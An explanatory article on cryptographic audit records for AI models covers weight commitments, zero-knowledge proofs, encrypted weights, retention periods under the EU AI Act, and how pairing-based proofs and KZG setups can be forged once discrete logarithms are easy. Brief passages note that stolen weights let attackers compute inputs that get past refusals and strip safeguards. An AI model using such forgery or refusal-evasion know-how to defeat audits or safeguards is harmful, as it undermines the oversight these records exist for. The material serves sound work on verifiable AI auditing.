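# Long-term cryptographic assumptions behind audit records of AI models

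## What is in a cryptographic audit record of an AI model?

A cryptographic audit of an AI model lets outsiders check claims about the model without holding its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer instead provides short values that commit it to a particular set of weights, proofs about what the model computes, and sometimes an encrypted copy of the model that others can run but not read. These items, with their signatures and dates, make up the audit record. Almost all of them depend on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a certain mathematical problem would take too long to solve in practice. An assumption that looks safe on the day of the audit may no longer look safe ten years later.

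The developer trained the model and holds its weights. The auditor, who may work for a regulator, a government testing institute or a customer, checks a claim while the developer can still answer questions. The later reader could be a judge, an accident investigator or a thief with a copy of the auditor's disk. They open the record years afterwards, with only the file and whatever computers exist by then.

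Developers have several reasons to withhold a model's weights. Training is very expensive, and the resulting parameters are valuable intellectual property (Wang, 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*). Models can also memorise sensitive training examples and leak them (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *zkLLMPoT*). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how outside researchers struggle to gain access as a result. It also treats the companies' worries about security, privacy and intellectual property as legitimate.

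The EU's AI Act, however, requires evidence of compliance for many industrial systems. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that disclosing the model would provide this evidence but compromise the model as an asset. The paper also cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently under test than on the road. A model vendor could similarly report safety results for one set of weights and serve customers another.

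Auditors already want secrecy on both sides. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute kept a biology dataset private and Anthropic kept its model weights private. Cryptography is one way to arrange this. Secure hardware can do it faster, but then everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short value that fixes data, such as a model's weights, without showing the data. It is binding if nobody can open it to two different sets of data, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares it to a fingerprint: after publishing it, the developer can no longer change the data, but can still reveal the values at chosen positions and prove that they match the commitment.

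The simplest commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The commitment is binding as long as nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same string. For large models, it helps to hash the weights in pieces, then hash the results together in pairs until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, identifies the model by such a root.

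Many other systems use elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point g by a number m is quick. Recovering m from g and the product is the discrete logarithm problem, and at the sizes in use no ordinary computer can do it in feasible time. Liang and colleagues arrange each table of weights as a matrix and commit to every row m₁, …, mₙ with a Pedersen commitment:

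C = m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + mₙgₙ + ρh

Here the gᵢ and h are public points whose discrete logarithms relative to one another nobody knows, and ρ is a fresh random number. The last term makes C uniformly random whatever the row contains. For every possible row, some ρ would give the same C, so even an attacker with unlimited time learns nothing about the row from C. Without that term, an auditor who suspected a particular row could compute its commitment and confirm the guess. This is a practical worry because the proof system works with weights rounded to a small range of values.

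The same fact limits the binding, because other openings of C exist and only the difficulty of discrete logarithms keeps a dishonest developer from finding one. Cryptographers call such a guarantee computational because it holds only against attackers with limited computing power. A statistical guarantee holds against any attacker, up to a negligible error. The Pedersen commitment is computationally binding and statistically hiding, and its hiding is perfect, meaning the error is zero. No commitment much shorter than the weights can be statistically binding, because there are more possible weight files than possible commitments, so some files must share a commitment.

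### Proofs

A commitment by itself does not show how well the model performs, so the developer also needs a proof of a statement such as "the weights inside this commitment score 0.91 on these test questions".

The proof's two important properties are soundness and zero knowledge. Soundness means that a false statement cannot be given a proof that passes the check. In an audit, this stops a developer from swapping in other weights, changing the declared architecture or inflating the score. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people earning under $30,000, where a citizen can prove that they qualify without disclosing their income. In an audit, the proof keeps the model's weights private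 in the same way.

To prove something about a neural network, the developer first rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. Checking every step would take the auditor as long as running the model, so many systems use a shortcut called the sumcheck protocol. It lets the developer prove that 2ⁿ numbers add up to a claimed total without the auditor having to add them. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of this kind. In each of n short rounds, the developer sends a polynomial of low degree and the auditor replies with a random number. If the total is false, the developer has to send a false polynomial to match it. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the developer can get away with cheating in a given round only if the random number is one of those points. After the last round, only a claim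 about a single point remains, which the developer proves by opening the commitment there.

A proof like this has a statistical part and a computational part. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues add up the statistical errors of more than a thousand sumchecks and similar steps and get a total below 2⁻²⁰⁹, which would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The computational terms, which include the binding of the commitment, are much larger, at about 2⁻¹²⁸ each, and depend on discrete logarithms staying hard to compute.

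Someone who reads the audit record later cannot send the random challenges that an interactive proof requires. The Fiat-Shamir technique replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the developer can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it afterwards. A SNARK is a short, non-interactive proof that a computation was done correctly. Pairing-based SNARKs, such as Groth16 and systems using KZG commitments, use elliptic curves with a bilinear map, an operation that lets the verifier check products of hidden numbers. These proofs are very compact, but somebody has to create their public parameters from a secret number, the trapdoor, and anyone who knows it can forge proofs.

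### Encrypted weights

Proofs suit questions that the auditor is willing to share with the developer. An auditor who wants to keep the test data private needs another method, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on ciphertexts without decrypting them. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works when the model is what needs protection. The owner encrypts the model and sends it to the other party, who runs it on their own data and sends back the encrypted result. The owner, who alone has the key, decrypts the result and returns the answer.

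The usual scheme for neural networks is CKKS, which handles approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of Ring-LWE, the problem of solving noisy linear equations with added algebraic structure. Attacks on such problems search for short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points, hence the name lattice-based cryptography.

Computing on encrypted data is slow. CryptoNets, an early system, took 250 seconds to run a small network on encrypted images of handwritten digits. Ren and colleagues save time by encrypting only the most important neurons. Much larger models can now run when only the user's input is encrypted. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token input in about six minutes on one GPU. Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation,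 since nearly every multiplication would then involve two ciphertexts.

Encryption provides secrecy but not soundness. Ren and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol, but a developer who decrypts a bad result could report a better one. Unlike a Pedersen commitment, encryption also leaves the full weights on the auditor's disk, in a form that anyone who solves the underlying lattice problem can read.

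### The parts of a record and what they rest on

An audit also needs signatures and timestamps, though they get less attention than proofs. If a developer knows the test questions before committing, it can train the model on them, and the proof of a high score will still be valid. Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer commit before the auditor chooses the questions. The auditor knows this order was followed, but a later reader can learn it only from dates, which need their own protection. A trusted authority can sign a hash of the file together with the time. Alternatively, the commitment can be posted on a public ledger, as Sharma (2026) proposes in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, where a bank publishes a commitment to its customer records so that an auditor can later check whether someone trained a model on them.

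| Part of the record | What it is for | Common construction | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment, elliptic-curve kind | Fixes which weights the audit concerned | Pedersen commitment | Binding: discrete logarithms. Hiding: none needed |
| Weight commitment, hash kind | Same | Merkle root over randomised pieces | Binding: no collisions in the hash. Hiding: the hash leaks nothing useful |
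| Proof of an evaluation result | Ties a score to the committed weights | Pairing-based SNARK | Soundness: discrete logarithms and stronger assumptions about pairings, a secret trapdoor, usually a hash function. Zero knowledge: usually none needed |
| Encrypted weights | Lets the auditor run private tests | CKKS | Secrecy: Ring-LWE |
| Signatures | Show who issued each item | ECDSA or RSA; ML-DSA in newer systems | Discrete logarithms; factoring; Module-LWE and a related lattice problem |
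| Timestamps | Show when each item existed | Signed hash, or entry on a public ledger | Those of the signature and the hash; a ledger also needs honest operators |

Quantum computers threaten some of these families much more than others. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer calculate discrete logarithms and factor integers quickly, which would break the elliptic-curve, pairing and RSA entries. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, reduces the number of steps in a brute-force search to roughly its square root. Inverting a 256-bit hash would then take around 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, which is still far out of reach. Grover's algorithm offers no comparable shortcut against LWE, and Shor's does not apply to it. Neither algorithm affects a statistical guarantee.

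### Audits that developers can already run

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combined the building blocks for ordinary machine-learning models. Its method lets a developer publish benchmark results with a proof for every answer, each tied to the same hash of the private weights. A customer who later doubts that the advertised model is the one in use can pick an output and demand a new proof with a matching hash. The software, ezkl, uses the Halo2 proof system with KZG commitments. The parameters for KZG come from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret.

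Even the largest language model had only 250 thousand parameters. It took 2,781 seconds per proof and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key, though checking a proof took under three seconds. South and colleagues already considered long retention. For settings such as approved medical models, they suggest that a provider can answer users at once, keep the inputs and outputs, and prove them only when somebody asks. They concede that a late proof is slightly weaker evidence, because it shows that the provider has a model that can produce the output, but not that this model produced it at the time.

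Provers designed for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can handle much larger models. One of them, zkLLM, proves a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on a single GPU, according to Xia and colleagues. The system of Liang and colleagues comes closest to a full audit. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as prediction loss, a fairness gap or a score on prompts the model should refuse. The developer then commits to the weights, the auditor reveals the test text, and the developer proves the model's result on that measure. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds and the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds. The auditor checks about 17 to 20 megabytes of proof in less than half a second. The proving times are sums of separately measured operations on synthetic data, so a complete run on a real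 model could well be slower. Liang and colleagues warn that such a certificate is not a general guarantee of safety, since it covers one stated measure on one set of texts.

Wang describes a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, that supports proofs of individual outputs. The developer publishes a hash of the parameters, proves each layer's computation in small segments and merges the proofs into one. The design needs no trusted setup, so there is no trapdoor to leak, but it still relies on a pair of elliptic curves.

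Xia and colleagues found no publicly available prover that uses only hash functions and can run a large language model from end to end. A developer who builds an audit record with public tools in 2026 will very probably rely on proofs whose security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

### A file from 2026, reopened in 2036

Suppose that early in 2026 a developer publishes a Pedersen commitment to the weights of a new model, and a timestamping authority dates it. The auditor then chooses a set of benchmark questions, and the developer provides a pairing-based SNARK showing that the committed weights score 91 percent on them. The auditor also has confidential tests, so the developer gives it the weights under CKKS encryption and decrypts the results. (This last step goes beyond the public systems described above, which encrypt either part of a small network or the user's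 input.) Both parties sign the audit record with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and the auditor archives it.

In 2036 the model is long out of service, and a court is hearing a claim over harm it caused. The plaintiffs say that the developer either never had a model as good as the audit record shows, or tested one model and sold another. The developer cites the audit record in its defense. The court's expert runs the old verification program on the proof, and it passes. The plaintiffs' expert replies that by now anyone with the right machine could have made a proof that passes, and could have forged the signatures and dates too. The encrypted weights are still in the auditor's archive, and an intruder who copied the archive in 2027 also has them.

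## Which guarantees must outlast the audit, and for how long?

In the 2036 courtroom, the proof no longer convinces anyone who did not check it earlier. If somebody also finds an attack on Ring-LWE, the intruder with the 2027 copy can read the developer's weights. The auditor can protect an old proof with newer cryptography until the assumption behind it fails, but nobody can do the same for a ciphertext that an intruder has already copied.

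Secrecy has to hold from the day the ciphertext leaves the developer until the weights no longer matter, because a single break during that period ends it permanently. Soundness, by contrast, has to hold only when someone checks.

*Post-Quantum Cryptography* (US National Security Agency, 2026) names two threats. "Harvest now, decrypt later" means storing ciphertexts today to read them once an attack exists. "Trust now, forge later" means that people rely on a check of signatures or proofs, and an attacker later learns to produce fakes that pass it. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials take the harvesting threat seriously because some data could still do damage a decade after it is collected. Harvesting usually requires tapping a network, but in an audit with homomorphic encryption, the developer delivers the ciphertext.

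### Does soundness matter only on the day of the audit?

The assumption behind a proof has to outlast the audit if people who come to the record later are to rely on the proof. The auditor needs the assumption to hold only until the audit is over, because a later break cannot undo a check the auditor has already made.

Suppose the auditor ran the verification program in March 2026 and it accepted the proof. If the developer could not compute discrete logarithms at the time and did not know the trapdoor, it could not have forged the proof, so the committed weights did score 91 percent. A quantum computer built in 2034 does not change what the developer could do in 2026. The auditor can still rely on the result, and so can a regulator who trusts the auditor.

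The guarantees must hold against the developer's actual ability, which may exceed what the public knows. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. These discoveries were behind an NSA advisory that month. The companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). An auditor of an AI company has to allow for the company learning of a break first.

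The court's expert in 2036 never saw the audit and is in a worse position, because a forgery made that year would also pass the verification program. The expert needs evidence that this exact file existed before anyone could have forged it. Timestamps can provide that if they are still secure. The auditor could also testify, but the parties chose a cryptographic proof so that nobody would have to take anyone's word. For people who did not see the audit, the assumption therefore has to hold until the last of them has checked the proof, or until someone has protected the file by other means.

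Now suppose that the court wants to run its own tests and orders the developer to open the weight commitment. The Pedersen commitment to a row of weights was C = m₁g₁ + … + mₙgₙ + ρh. A machine that computes discrete logarithms can find numbers aᵢ such that gᵢ = aᵢh, which turns the commitment into a single multiple of h:

C = (m₁a₁ + … + mₙaₙ + ρ)h

The developer can now pick any other row m′₁, …, m′ₙ and calculate a random number ρ′ that makes the bracket come out the same:

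ρ′ = ρ + (m₁ − m′₁)a₁ + … + (mₙ − m′ₙ)aₙ

A toy example shows how little work this takes. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 11, with one weight and g = 3h. A commitment to the weight 4 with ρ = 5 is C = (3·4 + 5)h = 17h = 6h. To open it to the weight 7 instead, the developer needs a ρ′ for which 3·7 + ρ′ equals 6 modulo 11, so ρ′ = 7 works. Someone who never knew the original weight, such as a rival, can do the same after computing the discrete logarithm of C, and could therefore open the developer's commitment to a model of their own.

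Even the auditor who made the successful check in 2026 cannot tell whether the weights now before the court are the ones that were checked. The auditor still knows that the developer once held weights that matched C and scored 91 percent. A new proof does not settle the question either, which is a problem for the late, on-demand proofs that South and colleagues suggested. If the old commitment uses elliptic curves, a proof made in 2036 with the newest method shows only that the developer knows some opening of C with the stated property, and by then the developer can open C to any model of the right size.

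These differences should affect the choice of proof system. Scaramuzza and colleagues advise architects to pick the system with the most of five desirable properties, which include resistance to quantum computers, short proofs and a setup without a trapdoor. Counting properties gives quantum resistance the same weight in every audit. But it adds almost nothing to a proof that the auditor checks at once and nobody checks again, while a proof meant for a court in 2036 may be worthless without it. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework with ezkl and a Groth16 tool, both of which depend on elliptic curves.

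### Zero knowledge is a form of secrecy

Soundness and zero knowledge are both properties of proofs, but zero knowledge resembles encryption in how long it must last. Anyone who keeps a copy of a proof can analyse it for decades. If the proof contains hidden information about the weights, that information must stay hidden for as long as the weights are worth protecting.

Whether a proof could later reveal anything about the model's weights depends on the kind of zero knowledge it provides. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by describing a simulator, a procedure that produces valid-looking proofs without knowing the weights. For Groth16, the simulator uses the trapdoor, and its fake proofs follow exactly the same probability distribution as real ones. This is statistical zero knowledge with an error of zero. A real proof therefore carries no information about the weights, and no later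 discovery can change that.

In computational zero knowledge, real and simulated proofs differ, and only the computational difficulty of telling them apart protects the weights. An attacker who can do this in 2036 may learn something from a proof published in 2026.

In the running example, anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover the trapdoor from the public parameters and forge proofs at will. The elliptic-curve parts of the audit record therefore lose their soundness and binding, but the genuine proof and the Pedersen commitment still reveal nothing about the weights. The CKKS ciphertext is the only item in the record from which a later attacker could recover the weights.

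In software, this guarantee is usually only computational, strictly speaking, because the random numbers that mask the weights come from a generator that stretches a short seed. An attacker who recovered the seed could remove the masks. Searching for a 256-bit seed is infeasible even with Grover's algorithm, so the danger is small as long as the generator is sound. Zero knowledge also does not hide what the developer makes public, which includes the score and any questions and outputs published with it.

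### Mosca's inequality

How early does a developer have to act? Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, offers a simple test. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to switch to safer cryptography, and z the number of years until someone can break the present kind. There is reason to worry if

x + y > z

The switching time matters because people keep encrypting new data the old way until the switch is complete. The last of that data is encrypted after y years and must stay secret for another x years.

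For the encrypted weights, the period starts with the audit in early 2026. The NSA's timetable is a rough guide to y: new commercial equipment for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms by 2027, and older systems are to be retired by 2030. Some companies now plan to move faster. OpenAI and Anthropic aim for the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, as BagheeraAltered reports. These plans all replace elliptic curves and RSA, mostly with lattices. CKKS already uses lattices, so its users would have to move to larger parameters or stop handing out encrypted weights. Four years is a cautious guess for y. The ten years used here for z is only to illustrate the arithmetic.

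If the weights matter for two years, x + y is 6, which is less than the 10 years until the break. Weights that a developer encrypts in 2030 would be obsolete by 2032, four years before the break. If the weights matter for fifteen years, x + y is 19. An attacker could read the weights from the 2026 audit during their last five sensitive years, from 2036 to 2041, and weights from a 2030 audit from 2036 to 2045. A faster switch would protect only the later models. Migration can't protect a copy of the 2026 ciphertext that is already on someone else's disk, so even with y effectively zero, x + y is 15, which is still more than 10.

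Because z is unknown, the result is a probability. Mosca put the chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used key size, at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. If the chance of a break were a constant 5 percent each year, a secret that must last two years would have about a 10 percent chance of leaking, and one that must last fifteen years would have about a 54 percent chance.

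Mosca was writing about quantum computers, but the inequality applies to any kind of break. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers is harder to plan for because it may need only a paper and some code, whereas building a quantum computer takes years of engineering that outsiders can partly follow.

### How long do weights stay sensitive?

Guarantees that protect a model's commercial value seem to need to last a year or two, because rivals catch up quickly and some of them publish their weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities,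 finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These figures may make open models look somewhat closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. This matters for audits before a launch, when the weights are further ahead of anything public. Even so, the longest of these lags plus a generous period before release comes to less than two years.

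Falling prices also suggest that a stolen model loses value within a few years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 per year, and slower declines on two mathematics benchmarks, 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, the price falls about 34-fold in three years. A thief who decrypts a 2026 model in 2029 would have worked hard to get something that others sell for very little. The thief could probably run an equivalent at home, since the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

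Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise, under Commitment 6 of its *Safety and Security* chapter (2025), to protect the weights of their most advanced models against theft. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. Otherwise it lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer that has given an auditor encrypted weights cannot be sure of ever meeting the deletion condition, because every copy has to be deleted.

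But two models with the same benchmark score have not memorised the same data, and sensitive training examples do not become harmless when the model that memorised them is outdated. If a model from 2026 can reproduce part of a patient's medical history, the passage may still harm the patient in 2050. A better open-weight model does not make that passage public unless it was trained on the same text. For a model that has memorised such data, x is closer to a human lifetime than to a product cycle, so Mosca's inequality gives reason to worry on almost any estimate of z.

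Dangerous capabilities are a harder case. A company that serves a model can filter requests and cut off customers who misuse it, but someone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training and run the model without supervision. The danger lasts as long as the capability adds to what attackers can get elsewhere, which in some areas may not be long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Keeping secret an older model with the same skill would protect very few people. Software also changes, so knowledge of particular flaws goes out of date.

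People cannot patch their bodies the way they patch browsers, so a 2026 model that can help with biological weapons stays dangerous for as long as developers and governments keep such help out of public models. The small average lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how long that will be, because a model can score well on average and still lack one ability. To estimate x for a dangerous model, a developer would have to compare it with open models on that ability alone.

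Old weights can also reveal information about newer models, because developers usually reuse architectures, training data and sometimes the weights themselves. With a model's weights, an attacker can calculate inputs that get past its refusals instead of finding them by trial and error, and such inputs often work on related models too. The weights of a retired model might therefore help someone attack its replacement. How long this risk lasts depends on how much each model reuses from the one before, which outsiders seldom know.

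A set of weights must stay secret for as long as the longest-lived secret inside it. A small model trained on public text may need only a year or two of secrecy, while one trained on hospital records may need fifty, even if nobody would pay for its capabilities by then. The auditor's confidential test questions also need a secrecy period if the developer ever receives them in encrypted form. Ordinary benchmark questions lose their value once the auditor stops using them, but questions about dangerous biology may contain information that is hazardous in itself.

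### How long must records last?

European law sets more definite retention periods for the rest of the audit record. Article 18 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The code of practice covers general-purpose models. Its *Transparency Chapter* (2025) is open to all providers of these models, while its *Safety and Security Chapter* concerns only the most advanced models, which its drafters estimate have perhaps 5 to 15 providers. *Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that Article 19 of the Act sets a much shorter minimum for automatic logs.

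| Provision | What the provider keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation, quality management papers and declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |
| Transparency chapter, Measure 1.1 | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
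| Safety and Security chapter, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations with results, and safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Safety and Security chapter, Measure 9.4 | Information on serious incidents | 5 years after the incident or the document, whichever is later |

None of these provisions mentions cryptographic proofs, but a developer that uses a proof to support an evaluation result would have good reason to keep the proof with the description of that evaluation. Under Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter, developers should also retain the documentation as evidence and protect it from unintended alterations. An old signature that anyone can forge would be weak evidence that the documentation is unaltered.

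For a model that goes on the market in 2026, the ten years end in 2036, but some records will have to last longer. If the model is involved in a serious incident in 2035, its developer has to keep the incident file until at least 2040, and investigators may well want to compare it with the original audit. The ten-year period also starts when the model or system goes on the market, not when it is withdrawn. On a plain reading, if a system stays in use for twelve years, the duty to keep its documentation could end before the system is withdrawn.

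Mosca's inequality also applies to these records, with the retention period in place of the secrecy period. Suppose developers issue elliptic-curve proofs from the first audit in 2026 until 2030 and keep each for ten years. Then x + y is 14 years, so a break of elliptic curves ten years after the first audit would leave the 2030 proofs open to doubt for their last four years. Unlike the secrecy of weights, the proofs' value as evidence can still be saved by renewing the records before the break.

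None of the retention rules in the table requires an auditor to keep encrypted weights, and every year they are stored gives thieves another chance to copy them. An auditor who stores the whole audit as one file with one deletion date will either delete evidence too soon or keep the encrypted weights too long. The Safety and Security chapter suggests encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keeping a register of every place that holds a copy. Users of homomorphic encryption commonly choose 128-bit security because higher levels slow the computation, so weights encrypted with CKKS may fall short of the suggested 256 bits from the first day.

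The developer may also go out of business before the period ends. Article 18 lets each EU member state decide how authorities can get the documents if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. An investigator could then have the audit record but no original weights to compare it with, and there may be nobody to ask for a new proof.

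## What happens to pairing-based proofs when discrete logarithms become easy?

The machine that the plaintiffs' expert described in the 2036 courtroom has to run only once to compute the trapdoor for a pairing-based proof system. A laptop can then forge proofs for every model that relied on the same parameters. The weights behind genuine proofs mostly stay secret, however. Both results follow from a small amount of algebra.

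### Hidden numbers and pairings

For a public point G on an elliptic curve, [a] denotes the product aG. Adding p copies of G together gives the zero point, where p is a large prime, so arithmetic on the numbers in brackets is modulo p. On BLS12-381, a curve that many proof systems use, p is about 2²⁵⁵. Recovering a from [a] is the discrete logarithm problem.

Someone who sees [a] and [b] can compute [a + b] or [5a] without learning a or b, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute [ab]. A pairing partly fills this gap. It is a map e that takes one point from each of two groups, marked here with the subscripts 1 and 2, and satisfies

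e([a]₁, [b]₂) = e([ab]₁, [1]₂)

A verifier can therefore test whether a hidden number c equals ab by comparing e([a]₁, [b]₂) with e([c]₁, [1]₂). The pairing's output lies in a third group and cannot be used as an input to another pairing, so the verifier can check products of two hidden numbers but not of three. Below, points without a subscript belong to the first group.

### How a KZG commitment works

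*Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* introduced the KZG commitment scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. A KZG commitment is a single elliptic-curve point, no matter how many weights it covers, and the proof that opens it at one position is also a single point.

1. A setup procedure picks a random secret t, publishes the points [1], [t], [t²], …, [tⁿ] and [t]₂, and destroys t.
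2. The developer uses the weights f₀, …, fₙ as the coefficients of a polynomial f(X) = f₀ + f₁X + … + fₙXⁿ. The commitment is C = f₀[1] + f₁[t] + … + fₙ[tⁿ] = [f(t)], the value of the polynomial at a number the developer does not know.
3. The auditor names a number z, and the developer answers with y = f(z). Because f(X) − y is zero at X = z, it is divisible by X − z. The developer computes the quotient q(X) and sends the opening proof π = [q(t)].
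4. The auditor checks that e(π, [t − z]₂) = e(C − [y], [1]₂), which holds exactly when q(t)(t − z) = f(t) − y.

A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 13 and the secret t = 5. The developer's weights are 3, 2 and 1, so f(X) = 3 + 2X + X². Since f(5) = 38, which is 12 modulo 13, the commitment is C = [12]. The auditor asks for the value at z = 2. The true answer is 11, and dividing f(X) − 11 by X − 2 gives X + 4, so the opening proof is [5 + 4] = [9]. The check passes because 9·(5 − 2) = 27 and 12 − 11 = 1 are equal modulo 13.

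Now suppose the developer wants to answer 6 instead. The division leaves a remainder:

f(X) − 6 = (X + 4)(X − 2) + 5

To pass the check, the developer would have to add the point [5/(t − 2)] to the honest opening proof, but they have no feasible way to compute it from the published powers of t. Kate and colleagues base their scheme's binding on this difficulty. Their strong Diffie-Hellman assumption is that nobody who sees the powers can find both a number c and the point [1/(t + c)].

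Anyone who knows t can simply divide. For any value y′, the forged opening proof is

π′ = (C − [y′]) / (t − z)

where dividing a point by a number means multiplying it by the number's inverse modulo p. In the toy version, C − [6] is [6] and t − z is 3, so π′ = [2]. The auditor compares 2·3 with 12 − 6, finds them equal and accepts the false answer.

The forger used only the published commitment and did not need to know f. A rival who knew t could therefore forge proofs about a developer's committed weights without having seen them, including a proof that the model failed a safety test it had passed.

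In a full proof system, the prover commits to many polynomials that together describe a computation. The verifier asks for their values at random points and checks that the values satisfy a few equations. A forger who knows t can commit to anything, choose values that satisfy the equations, and forge openings to match. The forger could change the 91 percent in the 2026 record to 99 percent or 12 percent with equal ease.

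### Forging a Groth16 proof

Groth (2016), in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, described a system whose proofs consist of just three points, [a], [b]₂ and [c]. The setup uses five secret numbers, α, β, γ, δ and x, and publishes points that contain them in carefully chosen combinations. The verifier uses pairings to check one equation:

ab = αβ + s + cδ

Here s is a number that depends on the secrets and on the public statement, such as the weight commitment and the claimed score. A prover without the secrets can satisfy the equation only by combining the published points according to a correct run of the computation. A prover with the secrets can pick a and b at random and solve for the remaining number:

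c = (ab − αβ − s) / δ

Again modulo 13, let α = 2, β = 3, δ = 4 and s = 5, and suppose the forger picks a = 6 and b = 7. Then ab = 42, which reduces to 3, and c = (3 − 6 − 5)/4 = 11. The right side of the check is 6 + 5 + 44 = 55, which also reduces to 3. The forger did not run a model, and a different score would only have changed s.

Groth uses this recipe as the simulator in his proof of zero knowledge, and it also works on false statements. Anyone who knew the secrets could run it to forge proofs. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) likewise give their simulator the trapdoor in *ZKTorch*, a KZG-based proof system for neural networks.

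No one could tell such a forgery from a genuine proof by studying it, because in both, a and b are uniformly random and the equation then determines c. The definition of zero knowledge that Groth uses requires this to hold even for someone who knows the secrets.

Forging a Groth16 proof takes one discrete logarithm rather than all five secrets. The points [α] and [β]₂ are public, so the forger can use them as [a] and [b]₂. The term αβ then cancels, and c must equal −s/δ. Anyone can compute the point [s/γ] from the verifier's parameters, and multiplying it by −γ/δ gives [c]. The ratio γ/δ is the discrete logarithm of [γ]₂ to the base [δ]₂. Reusing published points would make the forgery conspicuous, but anyone can re-randomise a valid Groth16 proof to look like any other.

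### One discrete logarithm, however large the ceremony

A setup ceremony keeps the trapdoor from the people who create it. Each participant in turn picks a random number Δ and multiplies every published point [tⁱ] by Δⁱ to get [(tΔ)ⁱ]. The tutorial *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* also describes this update. The final secret is the product of all the contributions, so one honest participant is enough to keep it hidden. About 200 people took part in a 2018 ceremony for the digital currency Zcash.

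A setup ceremony does not protect against someone who can compute discrete logarithms. The finished parameters contain [t], whose discrete logarithm is t, so the attacker can compute t directly without finding the individual contributions. A ceremony with 100,000 participants is therefore as easy to break as one with a single participant.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google whitepaper, analyses the same weakness in Ethereum, a blockchain that uses KZG to check that data is available. It calls the extracted secret a "persistent, universal backdoor". Whoever computes t can sell it, and the buyers can use it without a quantum computer. The backdoor works until the operators create a new setup, which would last only until the attacker repeats the calculation. A new setup also doesn't protect existing audit records, because their proofs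 still refer to the old parameters.

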